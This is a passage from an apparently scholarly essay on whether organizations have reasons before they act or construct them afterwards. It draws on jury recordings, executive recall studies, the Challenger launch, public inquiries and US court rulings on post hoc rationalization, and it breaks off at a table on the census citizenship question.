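Langley and colleagues also pass on a story that circulated in Europe about another large car maker, whose top managers were said to have hired consultants to find out who in the company had "decided" to introduce a major new model. They suggest how this might have happened without anyone deciding. One employee makes a clay model of a speculative design, another sees what it would require of the engineers, and after thousands of small choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising, the company has a new car. They acknowledge that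 someone may have made the decision. They name neither the firm nor a source, so the story illustrates a possibility but is not evidence that it occurred.

An investigator may also trace a decision to the wrong event. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a company announces that it will build a factory, and a researcher traces the choice to the minutes of a board meeting. But the owner had decided six months earlier, when she visited the site. The minutes correctly record what the board did that day, but they don't show when the company became committed. Perhaps they also don't show what it was committed to, since one manager may have thought the board was choosing a site and another that it was betting on a larger market.

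Sometimes no document records what shaped a choice. The article opens with a father and daughter who wander through a furniture shop without liking anything until she spots a black stool. Within an hour they have chosen everything else for the apartment in black, white and grey. Seeing the stool determined those choices, but a researcher looking for its receipt would find none, because the shop had run out of the stools.

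The management writer Chester Barnard had already remarked that most executive decisions leave no direct evidence, but he assumed that the decisions existed. Langley and colleagues propose that in many cases they do not, and that "decision" is then a construct that observers use to attribute a commitment to people who simply acted. They compare this with murder law, which classes planned killings as first-degree and others as second-degree, and under which a person can therefore kill without having decided to.

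Their conclusion is more moderate than some of their examples. They say that the concept of a decision is "sometimes" artificial, and that perhaps more often some commitment comes before the action but is vague and confusing. They picture people converging on an image of what they will do, which gets sharper as they go. People in such a process may well have reasons from early on. The General Motors executive could not date the decisions, but colleagues who state their terms for agreeing to something are presumably thinking about its merits. The car maker is the harder case, because each employee could have had a good reason for a bumper or an advertisement without anyone having a reason for the car as a whole.

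### What the defenders of decisions replied

In 1990, Henry Mintzberg and Waters argued in *Does Decision Get in the Way?* that "decision" is a construct, and their article set off an exchange in the journal *Organization Studies*. According to Sminia's (2005) summary, Andrew Pettigrew, who had studied how large firms change over many years, sided with them in favouring a "change model", in which researchers follow what organizations do and how it changes over time. Richard Butler defended a "choice model". He warned against abandoning the concept of decision, since organizations do make decisions, even if these explain less than people used to think.

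Butler had evidence from his work with David Hickson on a study of 150 decision processes in 30 British organizations, published in 1986. They found three patterns, which Langley and colleagues place along a range from orderly to chaotic. The most orderly, which Hickson's group called "constricted", roughly followed Simon's sequence of diagnosis, design and choice.

Laroche (1995), in *From Decision to Action in Organizations*, offered a different defence of the idea of decision. He accepted much of the criticism, including the point that organizational life is continuous and doesn't divide neatly into episodes of deciding. But he argued that people in organizations believe in decisions, and that a theory of what they do has to take account of that belief. He called decision-making a social representation, a shared idea that affects how the people who hold it understand events and behave.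 Sminia counts him among the scholars who think the idea of decision-making helps managers make sense of their work more than it describes what they do.

If the managers of the depot firm had firmly believed that closing a site is something a company decides, one of them might have said, when staff ran short in August, that the firm was drifting towards a closure and that the board ought to consider it. The board would have received a paper with costs, alternatives and a recommendation, and its members would have weighed reasons that nobody had weighed before. So a belief in decisions can produce real ones. The same belief explains why a board member who hears of a closure a year later asks who decided it, and why the chief executive feels obliged to name a reason. Laroche's argument therefore gives an investigator grounds to expect more prior reasons than Starbuck did, and more invented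 ones too.

### When the plan comes first

Mintzberg and his co-author had also worked out what the opposite extreme would look like, an organization that does exactly what it planned. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treated strategy as a pattern in what an organization does over time, and asked what would have to be true for the pattern to be perfectly deliberate. They set three conditions:

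- The organization had precise intentions, in enough detail that nobody could doubt what it wanted before it acted.
- Virtually everyone in it shared those intentions, whether as their own or because they accepted them from their leaders.
- It carried them out exactly as intended, with no interference from markets, technology or politics.

A perfectly emergent strategy, by contrast, would be a consistent pattern that nobody intended. Mintzberg and Waters expected both extremes to be rare. Hardly any organization could meet all the conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy, and it is hard to imagine people acting with no intention anywhere in the organization. They sorted the strategies they had found in their research into eight types between these extremes. Planned strategies were near the deliberate end, and "consensus" strategies, in which people drift into the same pattern without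 central direction, were near the emergent end.

These conditions are much stricter than what is needed for a prior reason. In the version of the depot story where the chief executive quietly arranges the closure to save money, there is a prior reason, but the strategy is far from perfectly deliberate because almost nobody shares the intention. Similarly, a firm may plan in January to open ten shops but manage only four because interest rates rise. In January, the firm already had its reason for opening those four. The rarity of perfectly deliberate strategies would therefore not show that prior reasons are rare.

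Critics of Weick have made a similar point about sensemaking. Gioia and Mehra, reviewing his book in 1996, objected that people also try to make sense of a future they hope to bring about. In 2002 Gioia, Corley and Fabbri argued that members of an organization often reinterpret its history so that it leads towards the future they want. Sandberg and Tsoukas (2015), in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, list the neglect of forward-looking sensemaking among the main limitations of Weick's approach. They also complain that researchers study disruptions and neglect the sense people make during routine work.

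The critics are right that people look ahead, and Weick had taken from Schutz the observation that people picture a project as already completed. But people can also construct a forward-looking reason after they have acted. Starbuck pointed out that threats and opportunities justify actions by what may happen, which leaves more room for fantasy than problems do because no record can contradict them yet. He mentions oil companies that presented their exploration as a public-spirited response to OPEC's control of prices. If a firm starts building a warehouse in 2025 and describes it in its 2026 strategy as the first step in a regional expansion, the strategy looks forward, but expansion was a prior reason for building only if somebody was thinking about it before construction began.

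### Absorbed practice and deliberate reflection

In his 2020 essay, Weick partly accepted the critics' argument. He adopted a distinction from Sandberg and Tsoukas (2020), in *Sensemaking Reconsidered*, between the sense people have of a task while they are absorbed in it, which they call immanent, and the sense they make when they stop and think. They illustrate absorbed practice with a study of home-care workers in Sweden. Experienced workers helping an elderly person have a feeling for where the encounter is going and adjust what they do from moment to moment, so they look ahead without considering options.

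When something interrupts their work, people start to pay deliberate attention. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had to do so in January 2009, when birds struck US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York. In an interview soon afterwards and a book published that year, he described how he considered LaGuardia airport, then Teterboro, and rejected both before landing on the Hudson River. Sandberg and Tsoukas point out that he was flying the plane throughout, and that he judged each possibility partly by how the aircraft had responded to his earlier attempts. If his account is accurate, he weighed reasons before he committed himself, even though he had hardly any time.

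Weick matched absorbed practice with Kierkegaard's life "lived forward" and deliberate practice with life "lived backward". He cautioned that researchers focus on looking back because absorbed experience is fleeting and harder to see. To illustrate how closely experience and understanding can be tied together, he cited Scott Snook's study of an April 1994 incident in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook concluded that the pilots had not "decided" to pull the trigger. He asked instead what the situation meant to them, and was uncomfortable to find that he might have made the same mistake in their circumstances.

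Snook's approach helps explain how competent people come to do such a thing, but the pilots still had a reason for firing. They fired because they had already mistaken the helicopters for hostile ones, whether or not they ever stopped to choose between firing and holding back. An inquiry could identify this cause, and the pilots could have reported it truthfully.

Weick's two categories also have no obvious place for deliberation about the future. He associates deliberation with looking back, whereas Sandberg and Tsoukas describe deliberate sensemaking as looking both back and ahead, as when managers spend a day away from the office working out where their organization has been and where it should go. People planning next year's budget are deliberating about things they have not yet done, and reasons that precede action most often come from this kind of deliberation.

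### Where a prior reason is likely to exist

According to Starbuck, old, large and formal organizations such as banks, churches and accounting firms have the most action generators, and new or entrepreneurial ones have fewer. Langley and colleagues observe that bureaucracies also require a formal commitment before every action. There is little contradiction between these claims because they mostly concern different kinds of action. A bank opens its branches each morning without anyone considering whether to, but it would not buy another bank without months of papers and approvals.

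| What happens | Is a prior reason likely? | Who would have had it |
|---|---|---|
| A standing routine runs again | Not for this occasion | Whoever set the routine up, unless they merely copied it |
| A skilled worker carries on with a familiar task | Seldom one that anyone has put into words, until something interrupts | The worker |
| A formal organization makes a large or unusual commitment | Yes, and usually in writing | Those who proposed and approved it, possibly well before the recorded date |
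| The owner of a small firm changes its direction | Yes, but often with no record | The owner |
| Many departments gradually produce a result together | For the steps, often not for the result | Staff in each department |

Size matters mainly because it spreads the steps among people who do not know what the others are doing. How hard the action is to reverse also matters, apart from the pressure to justify it afterwards, because a firm that can undo something next week may just try it. *Decision Making: It's Not What You Think*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends something like this, which it calls "doing first": trying several things and keeping what works. A shop that tries three window displays does so to see which one sells. Its reason for using the winning display all year is a good one, but it could not have existed before the trial.

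Approval procedures complicate the table's third row. A manager who already wants a new warehouse still has to give a reason on the approval form, so she will write one down before building starts, even if she only thought of it when she saw the form. If the finance committee weighs that reason against other uses of the money and approves the warehouse because of it, then the committee had a prior reason that helped to produce the warehouse. If the committee approves whatever she sends, the reason made no difference, even though she wrote it down before building started.

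## How do later accounts compare with records made at the time?

The manager in the last example wrote a reason for her warehouse on an approval form before construction started, so an investigator could compare the form with what she says about the warehouse two years later. The theory of retrospective sensemaking needs tests like this, but few researchers have managed one. Organizations seldom let outsiders record their meetings, and by the time anyone takes an interest in a decision, the people who made it have usually explained it several times.

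### Forgetting, flattering and inventing

Suppose a manager's application form gives lower storage costs as the reason for her request, but she now tells an investigator that she wanted faster deliveries. She may have forgotten what she wrote. Or she may remember it but prefer to talk about deliveries, because they have improved since then while storage costs have risen. She may also never have had a reason. In that case, she copied the sentence about storage costs from an earlier application because the form had a box for a reason, and thought of deliveries when the investigator asked.

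These errors produce different patterns. Forgetting should get worse with time and make people look worse about as often as it makes them look better. Flattering revision consistently makes them look better, and probably depends on who is asking. An invented reason is the hardest to detect, because someone may have had a reason that was never recorded. To show that a reason was invented, a researcher needs either a very full record of the deliberation or an experiment in which the researcher introduced the real cause.

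O'Brien, Sommers and Ellsworth (2011), in *Ask and What Shall Ye Receive*, review research that relies on asking jurors about their trials, and warn of errors in jurors' accounts. In one study they cite, the interviews took place between three months and seven years after the trial. A juror who has joined a unanimous verdict may come to remember the earlier discussion as pointing towards it, usually without noticing the change. They also cite experiments in which people who believed they were attached to a lie detector gave more accurate and less respectable answers than other people did. This suggests that people can correct some of the distortion when they think it will be detected.

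In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people invented reasons for their answers. Some participants had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" in what looked like an unrelated task. When the researchers later asked them to name a laundry detergent, they were twice as likely as other participants to say "Tide". Asked why, they gave explanations such as that their mother used Tide, and did not mention the words. Their mothers may well have used it, but that cannot explain why the people who had memorized the words named it twice as often.

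### The recorded juries

In 1953 the University of Chicago Law School began a large study of the American jury with a million dollars from the Ford Foundation. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Jury Project*, its staff recorded the deliberations in five civil cases before the federal court in Wichita, Kansas, with permission from the judge and the lawyers but without telling the jurors. They wanted to find out whether interviews with jurors after a trial accurately described what had happened in the jury room, which is almost exactly the test needed for Weick's theory.

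Two staff members, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and Saul Mendlovitz, who later became a law professor, worked on the recordings. Eberle (2021), in *Was macht Geschworene zu Geschworenen?* ("What makes jurors jurors?"), reports that their supervisor, Fred Strodtbeck, asked them to listen to the tapes first and then interview the jurors about how the deliberation had gone. They published their findings in 1967 as a chapter of Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. Garfinkel coined the word "ethnomethodology" during the project to mean the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together.

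Garfinkel and Mendlovitz found that the jurors followed two sets of rules at once. Under the official rules, which the court had taught them, a good juror decides only on the law and the evidence, ignores sympathy, prefers what is legal to what is fair, and does not make up their mind before the court has finished its important business. Under the everyday rules, which people bring from home, a decision should take no longer than there is time for, should not require anyone to doubt what everybody knows, and should involve as little looking behind appearances as possible. Burns, in *Michael Lynch's law and science studies*, quotes Garfinkel's later remark that the jurors wanted to be legal and fair at the same time.

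In the interviews, the jurors could describe only the official rules. They also picked out the evidence that agreed with those rules, a practice that Garfinkel and Mendlovitz called "selective redeliberation". Jurors admitted only in private that some of their choices had been ambiguous. When an interviewer pointed out differences between their ideal version and what had actually happened, they became anxious and soon ended the interview. This pattern looks much more like flattering revision than forgetting, because fading memories would not all drift towards the judge's instructions. The anxiety suggests that some jurors half knew they were revising their accounts.

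Garfinkel and Mendlovitz wrote that "the outcome comes before the decision." In their view, the jurors did not understand what would make a verdict correct until they had reached one, and then went back over the discussion to find the "why".

The jurors still had reasons. Before the verdict, they had to settle how serious the harm was, what had caused it, who was to blame and what would put it right, and they argued over which witnesses to believe. On this account, though, they had no standard that the verdict had to meet.

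A hypothetical jury shows how a later account can differ from a record made at the time. Half the jurors want to award $5,000 and the other half $15,000, so they agree on $10,000. Then someone notices that the medical bills and lost wages add up to nearly that much, and a juror later tells an interviewer that the jury awarded the bills and wages. Both were in evidence, and the jury may have discussed them, but their sum did not produce the figure. The explanation is a rationalization, even though every statement in it is true. A tape of the deliberation would show that the jurors agreed on the figure before anyone added up the bills and wages.

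Eberle points out that Garfinkel and Mendlovitz's published chapter supports none of its claims with extracts from the jury transcripts or the interviews, so readers often cannot tell which of the two a statement rests on. His explanation is that the recordings were illegal and the two could not use them openly. When the recording became known, the US attorney general publicly censured the project, a Senate committee held a special hearing, and state legislatures passed laws against recording juries. Strodtbeck continued with experimental juries, and Garfinkel and Mendlovitz were apparently the only researchers who ever worked with the Wichita tapes.

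Most of what is known about how Garfinkel and Mendlovitz compared the juror interviews with the tapes also comes from later accounts. Garfinkel told the story several times, and Eberle found that the dates do not agree. Mendlovitz confirmed that the jurors were the only people who had not given permission, but he did so more than fifty years after the event, in a telephone interview about Goffman (*Remembering Erving Goffman*, 2009). The recordings and their purpose are well documented because they caused a public scandal. It is much less clear how systematically the two men compared each interview with each tape. They described one of their best-known figures, that a person is "95 per cent juror" before coming near the court, as an impression.

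Garfinkel's approach sets a further limit, because he studied only what people make visible to one another. He wrote in 1963 that there was no point in looking under the skull, since "nothing of interest is to be found there but brains". This is sensible for studying a jury's shared reason, because a reason that nobody voiced could not have persuaded the others. But if a juror had privately settled on a standard in the first hour and never mentioned it, the tape would not show it.

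Garfinkel and Mendlovitz thought the finding applied to everyday decisions in general. Eberle doubts this and accepts it only as a hypothesis for further research, though he adds that companies often use their strategy to justify successes nobody could have foreseen. The finding is more likely to hold for juries because their members are strangers who have to agree on a question they did not choose, under rules they have only just learned. A hiring panel with a sheet of official criteria is in a similar position. But a firm that buys only companies with a given rate of return has set that standard in advance, even if it may invent other reasons afterwards.

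### What chief executives said two years later

In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them what it had been two years earlier. Of the later reports, 58 percent did not agree with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated. He wrote that the errors appeared systematic, and suggested that they came either from faulty memory or from attempts to put past behaviour in a good light.

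How alarming a 58 percent disagreement rate is depends on how reliably an executive can give the same answer twice. Strategy researchers at the time often used a typology by Raymond Miles and Charles Snow, in which a "prospector" keeps looking for new markets, a "defender" protects the one it has, and two other types cover the remaining firms. Suppose, for illustration, that executives choose among four such types. If they chose at random both times, their answers would disagree 75 percent of the time. Now suppose they remember everything and aren't trying to look good, but find the descriptions hard to apply. If they picked the right type 61 percent of the time on each occasion and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three, their answers would disagree about 58 percent of the time.

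In *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that later reports are usable if the measure is adequately reliable, meaning it gives the same answer when nothing has changed, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to. They advised researchers neither to reject such reports nor to use them indiscriminately.

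In *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, Golden (1997) replied that Miller and colleagues had left out important aspects of his research and compared it inappropriately with other studies. He also denied that his article had led researchers to avoid retrospective data. As far as he could tell, they still used it, but perhaps with more precautions.

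The validation of the earlier reports affects how much of the disagreement can be attributed to the later ones. In the same illustration, if the earlier reports were right nine times out of ten, the later ones would have to be right only about 45 percent of the time to produce the same disagreement, so most of the error would lie in the later account. Systematic errors are also evidence that the gap is not only noise, because people who are merely confused by a questionnaire do not err mostly in one direction. Miller and colleagues are right, though, that the 58 percent cannot be treated as a general rate at which executives misremember. The questionnaire probably accounts for part of it, and a different one would have given a different number.

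Golden's design can detect forgetting and flattering revision, but it cannot easily tell them apart. A chief executive who has turned a cautious firm into an adventurous one, and now says that it was always adventurous, may be boasting. But O'Brien and colleagues cite research on a "consistency bias", which makes people overestimate how closely their past attitudes resemble their present ones, and this could lead someone with no wish to impress to give the same answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some executives answer anonymously and others in front of their boards. If the second group gave more flattering answers, the audience would be part of the cause.

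Golden's study cannot detect invented reasons, because it asked executives what the strategy was, not why the firm had adopted it. An executive could describe the old strategy correctly and still make up the reason for it. But executives who so often misreport what their firm was doing are unlikely to report the reason reliably. Products, budgets and branches might remind them of the strategy, but there may be nothing to remind them of why the firm chose it.

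### When the interviewer supplies the order

Golden could at least compare a later answer with an earlier one, but most research on how organizations decide has relied on interviews alone. That is why Schwenk's warning about interviewers' questions matters. An interviewer who asks when managers first recognized the problem, which options they considered, and why they chose one of them will probably get three answers in that order, even from honest managers.

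O'Brien and colleagues give an example of how a question can shape the answers people give. A judge told one of them that jurors in his court had no trouble understanding the law. His evidence was a questionnaire that asked whether they had had "any difficulty with the Court's instructions on the law", to which an overwhelming majority ticked "No". But researchers who observe how jurors apply such instructions consistently find that they struggle. The jurors were answering a yes-or-no question from the person who had given the instructions, and some presumably didn't know that they had misunderstood.

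If Schwenk is right, researchers who work from documents should find fewer tidy sequences than those who work from interviews. The decision research loosely fits this prediction. Witte, who relied on documents, found hardly any processes in the textbook order, while Hickson's group, which relied mainly on interviews with executives, found a pattern of processes that roughly followed it. But the two studied different decisions in different countries and judged them by different criteria. Documents also have gaps, as in the case of the black stool.

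Interview accounts are more trustworthy when people admit something that makes them look bad. In studies of American death penalty cases, a substantial number of jurors told interviewers that they had decided on the sentence before the trial was over, against the judge's instructions. O'Brien and colleagues find these admissions persuasive because the jurors made them despite wanting to look good. By the same reasoning, an executive who says "we never really decided, it just happened" is more believable than one who describes a careful choice, unless, for example, the firm is in court and "it just happened" is the safer answer.

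### The Challenger launch

The Wichita and Golden studies examined the memories of people who had acted. In the most thorough comparison, however, the mistaken later account came mostly from outsiders and was less flattering than the record made at the time.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A presidential commission investigated, and many people concluded that managers under schedule pressure had known about the danger and knowingly broken NASA's safety rules.

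The American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied corporate misconduct, began her research expecting to explain why NASA managers had broken safety rules when they launched the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she reported that they had not broken the rules. The presidential commission on the accident had examined almost 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages, and Vaughan had access to them at the National Archives. She also used transcripts of interviews by the commission's staff and conducted her own interviews.

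NASA had classed the booster joint as a part whose failure would destroy the shuttle, and managers had signed waivers that allowed flights to go ahead. Outsiders took the waivers to mean that the managers had set a safety rule aside. Vaughan found from the documents that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, which allowed such waivers but required written engineering grounds for them.

Vaughan also reconstructed how the engineers had reasoned from one flight to the next. In November 1981, the shuttle's second flight came back with an O-ring that hot gas had partly eaten away, which the designers had not expected. Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated from then on. Engineers noticed damage, formally recorded that the risk had increased, examined the evidence, and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Their reasons for accepting it were that the joint had a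 second ring behind the first, and that test rings they had deliberately cut still sealed with about three times the damage seen in flight. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought the argument from the test rings was bad. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and nobody could infer a margin of safety from it. Still, engineers wrote the argument down, signed it and presented it at reviews before the launches it justified, so it was not a reason constructed afterward. An inquiry that looked only for the reason a guilty manager would have had might miss it.

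Vaughan's evidence counts against any theory in which organizations only find their reasons after acting. The dated records also fit Weick's cycle closely. Engineers worked out what the damage meant after a flight had landed, and each document accepting the damage was both a later account of that flight and a prior reason for the next one.

Vaughan argued that the pressure to launch on schedule had become part of how people at NASA judged what was normal, so it influenced their assessments without anyone weighing it against safety. If she is right, the pressure helped cause the decisions but was not a reason anyone had considered beforehand, and no engineer would have written it on a form. The documents can show that the acceptable-risk argument existed before the launches, but not how much it influenced the decisions to launch.

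The documents also share a weakness with the warehouse manager's form. Engineers wrote many of them for reviews that had to end in a decision on whether to fly, and people with private doubts had some motive to leave those doubts out. But in July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his company in a memo that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". A reader who gives that memo more weight than Vaughan did will come closer to the accepted story. Vaughan gave more weight to the engineers' formal recommendations, which until the last evening were to keep flying while they worked on a better joint. Unlike the Wichita tapes, these papers are open to other researchers, who can check her judgement.

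Vaughan had enough written records to reject a motive that outsiders had supplied, the hardest kind of invented reason to disprove. The records are much thinner for the evening before the launch. Thiokol's charts survive, but nobody recorded the telephone conference. More than thirty people took part, and what they said is known almost entirely from testimony they gave after seven people had died. They were defending or regretting a public and irrevocable act, the situation in which Weick expected people to build their strongest justifications. Vaughan could compare their accounts with one another and with the charts, but where they disagreed about what somebody meant, she had no earlier record to consult.

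## Who decides what the official reason was?

Vaughan could challenge the accepted story of the Challenger launch because a presidential commission had already collected the documents and questioned the people involved. Most decisions are never investigated that closely. When one is, the account that survives is usually the one an official body has accepted. These bodies differ widely in how they treat reasons given after the event. A public inquiry gathers them, compares them with other evidence, and writes its own account, while American courts reviewing government agencies' decisions mostly refuse to consider them.

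### Piper Alpha and the writing of a report

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry and reported in 1990. He concluded that gas had probably escaped from a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance, and that the night shift had started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Much of the platform lay on the seabed and many of the people who could have explained what happened were dead, so he had to choose the most likely of several explanations.

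In *Authoritative sensemaking in a public inquiry report*, the management scholar Brown (2004) studied Cullen's report as a piece of writing. He argued that inquiry reports are stories that follow strict conventions, and that these conventions give them *verisimilitude*, the appearance of truth. He also called them "monological", meaning that a single voice tells the whole story.

This could work without a single false statement. Suppose two witnesses to an accident disagree about whether an alarm sounded before or after an explosion, and there is no other evidence. The investigators believe the first witness, and their report lists the time of the alarm between the times of the last routine inspection and the first emergency call. A reader will take all three times as equally certain. The report may leave out the second witness's account, or summarize it in a footnote in the investigators'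 own words.

Brown was mainly concerned with what inquiry reports leave out. He argued that they impose one version of events on their readers, take the politics out of disasters, make public institutions look legitimate, and calm people with myths about how much humans can control. A reader who learns that Piper Alpha burned because of a poor handover between shifts will probably conclude that better handovers would make platforms safe. Without that explanation, the reader might have asked how much danger oil workers should have to accept for the sake of production, which better procedures cannot settle.

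Cullen's findings fit this description only in part. He criticized the platform's operator and found the government's safety inspections superficial. He also recommended taking offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for oil production, and the government did so. A defender of Brown could reply that replacing a discredited regulator is how a state regains public trust. But if both praise and criticism make an institution legitimate, no finding could count against the theory. The text of a report also can't show whether its account is correct, because a correct report uses the same conventions. To find out whether Cullen was right about the pump, one would have to look at the engineering evidence.

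An inquiry's choices are easier to see when a second inquiry has examined the same event. Brown later studied the collapse of Barings, a British bank that failed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid enormous losses in an account numbered 88888. A board at the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings, blamed the collapse on Leeson's unauthorized trading and on controls so weak that nobody noticed it. Inspectors appointed in Singapore were much more sceptical of senior managers' claims that they had known nothing about the account. Both reports described the same trades and much the same losses. They differed most over what the managers had known, which is also the hardest thing to check afterwards.

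### After the report: Black Saturday

On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria killed 173 people and destroyed about 2,000 homes. A royal commission reported in July 2010 with 67 recommendations. The first was to revise the "Stay or Go" policy, under which householders decided early whether to defend their homes or leave well before a fire arrived. The commission wanted better warnings and more recognition that the worst days call for a different response.

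An inquiry report is supposed to settle what happened. Dwyer, Hardy and Maguire (2021), in *Post-Inquiry Sensemaking*, asked what the people who had to carry out this recommendation made of it. They interviewed 62 managers and specialists in Victoria's emergency organizations in 2014 and identified four overlapping phases:

- At first, staff set up committees and agreed that the old practices had failed on the day, but they did not know why or what to do instead. The report had left them more confused than before.
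- They then built new tools, including a system that sends one warning to phones, social media and the organizations' websites. One officer said "You couldn't opt out", since the government had appointed a monitor to check progress. Confusion fell.
- As the tools came into use, staff began to see warning the public as no less a part of their job than putting out fires. Confusion fell further.
- Finally, they started to wonder whether better warnings would lead people in the bush to stop planning for themselves, and whether any of it would work on another day like Black Saturday. Confusion rose again.

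The researchers acknowledge that these accounts are retrospective and that they worked out the order of the phases partly from the verb tenses people used. In 2014 the warning system was finished and working, so the people who had built it may have remembered the process as clearer than it was. Their worries about the next great fire were still unresolved, and so would have sounded more confused. Interviews in 2011 and 2012 might have shown a less steady fall in confusion.

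The interviews also suggest that an inquiry's account can shape what witnesses believe. A regional operations officer told the researchers he agreed with the commission that crews had concentrated on putting the fire out "at all costs" and done too little to keep the public informed. He may have thought so on the night of the fires or learned it from the hearings. An interviewer who now asks him why the crews acted as they did will find it difficult to separate the officer's memory from the commission's conclusion.

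### What inquiries find out

Brown's analysis focuses on how inquiries tell their stories, but inquiries also collect evidence that nobody would otherwise see. The Victorian commissioners could compel witnesses to testify under oath. They held 155 days of hearings, heard from 400 witnesses and received nearly 1,700 public submissions. The depot's chief executive, whose explanation satisfied a friendly board, would have had a much harder time in front of the commissioners, because a lawyer could have asked about the dates of the lease and the hiring freeze one by one.

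Inquiries can also correct an official falsehood. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, England, led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters, and police officers blamed the crowd. In 2012 an independent panel that had reviewed the surviving documents reported that changes to 116 police statements had removed or altered comments unfavourable to the police. The High Court then quashed the original inquest verdicts of accidental death. The panel's report was also a single-voice narrative, but it had an advantage over the account it replaced because the panel published the documents, so readers could compare the two versions of a statement themselves.

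One practical way to judge an inquiry is by whether it publishes its evidence, which later researchers can use to write a different account, as Vaughan did. Brown's worry about a single imposed version is much more serious when an inquiry publishes only its conclusions.

### Why courts refuse reasons supplied later

When an agency has to defend a decision in court, its lawyers look for good reasons to support it. The American rule on how to treat those reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the commission, which regulates the securities markets, was reviewing a utility company's plans to reorganize, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. Under the final plan, those shares would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The commission found no fraud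 or concealment, but it ruled that managers' duty of fair dealing forbids such purchases, and it made them give up the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest.

The commission said it was only applying principles that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The commission's lawyers then argued that managers have special power over the timing and course of a reorganization, and that the commission knew from experience how they could abuse it. The justices would not uphold the order on that basis, because they held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

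The Court reasoned that an appeal court may uphold a lower court that reached the correct result for the wrong reason, because the appeal court could have supplied the right reason itself. But Congress had given this judgement to the commission, so if the judges approved the order for a reason the commission had not adopted, they would be making the commission's decision for it.

The commission reconsidered the matter, reached the same result on the basis of its knowledge of reorganizations, and won when the case returned in 1947. The Supreme Court said that the agency had "recast its rationale". Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought this made judicial review a "hopeless formality". He was right in one respect, because an argument that had failed when lawyers made it in 1943 succeeded once the commission put it in its own opinion. But the commission had at least had to consider the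 argument before issuing the second order, whereas the argument had been offered for the first order only after it was issued.

The rule excludes later reasons whether they are true or false, and it does not test whether a reason is sincere. The commission seems to have sincerely believed its first reason, and it lost because that reason was wrong in law.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a policy that protected from deportation some people brought to the United States as children. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the policy on the ground that it was unlawful. A federal court in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a new memorandum with a fuller one. According to the Supreme Court, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded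 two months later with a memorandum explaining why Duke's decision was right, without withdrawing or replacing that decision.

The Court held that Nielsen could either explain more fully the reasons the department had when it acted or make a new decision with new reasons. She had not made a new decision, and the Court found that her explanation had little to do with Duke's, so it dismissed most of her reasoning as "post hoc rationalization". Lawyers use that phrase for any new reason given after the decision, even one that officials had privately held all along, so it covers more than rationalization in the strict sense.

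Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society's summary of his opinion, Nielsen's memorandum reasonably explained the decision and the Court should have judged the case on it. Her position was stronger than that of the lawyers in 1943, because she ran the department and had the authority to end the policy herself. Eidelson (2020), who had co-written a brief against the government in the case, defended the refusal to consider her memorandum in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*.

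There is a good argument for making Nielsen start again. Duke had presented the end of DACA as something the law required. If Nielsen had ended it as a matter of policy, the administration would have had to take public responsibility for that choice. By defending Duke's decision with new arguments, she could give policy reasons without making a new decision on policy grounds.

### The census question

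In both those cases, the judges compared a reason given at the time with one given later. The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was harder because the official reason was in the file before the official decision.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship for the first time since 1950. The Census Bureau expected the question to discourage some noncitizens from replying. Since the count determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives and how much federal money it gets, a group of states and cities sued.

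The one reason Ross gave was that the Department of Justice had asked for better data on citizens of voting age to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. His memorandum looked like a textbook decision. He described three options, explained why he rejected the Bureau's recommendation to use records from other agencies, chose a combination of two options, and weighed the risk that fewer people would reply.

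The government then had to give the court its administrative record, the materials Ross had considered. That record supported the memorandum. Soon afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a second memorandum "to provide further background and context". In it he disclosed that he had started thinking about the question in early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would request the question. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, the government did not contest the point, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

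| What happened | Where it came to light |
|---|---|
| Early 2017: Ross begins work on the question about a week after taking office | His second memorandum gave the year, and the added pages the details |
| 2017: his staff try to get a request from Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office | Added pages |
| 2017: Commerce asks the Justice Department to make the request | Second memorandum |
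| December 2017: the Justice Department sends its request | Original record |
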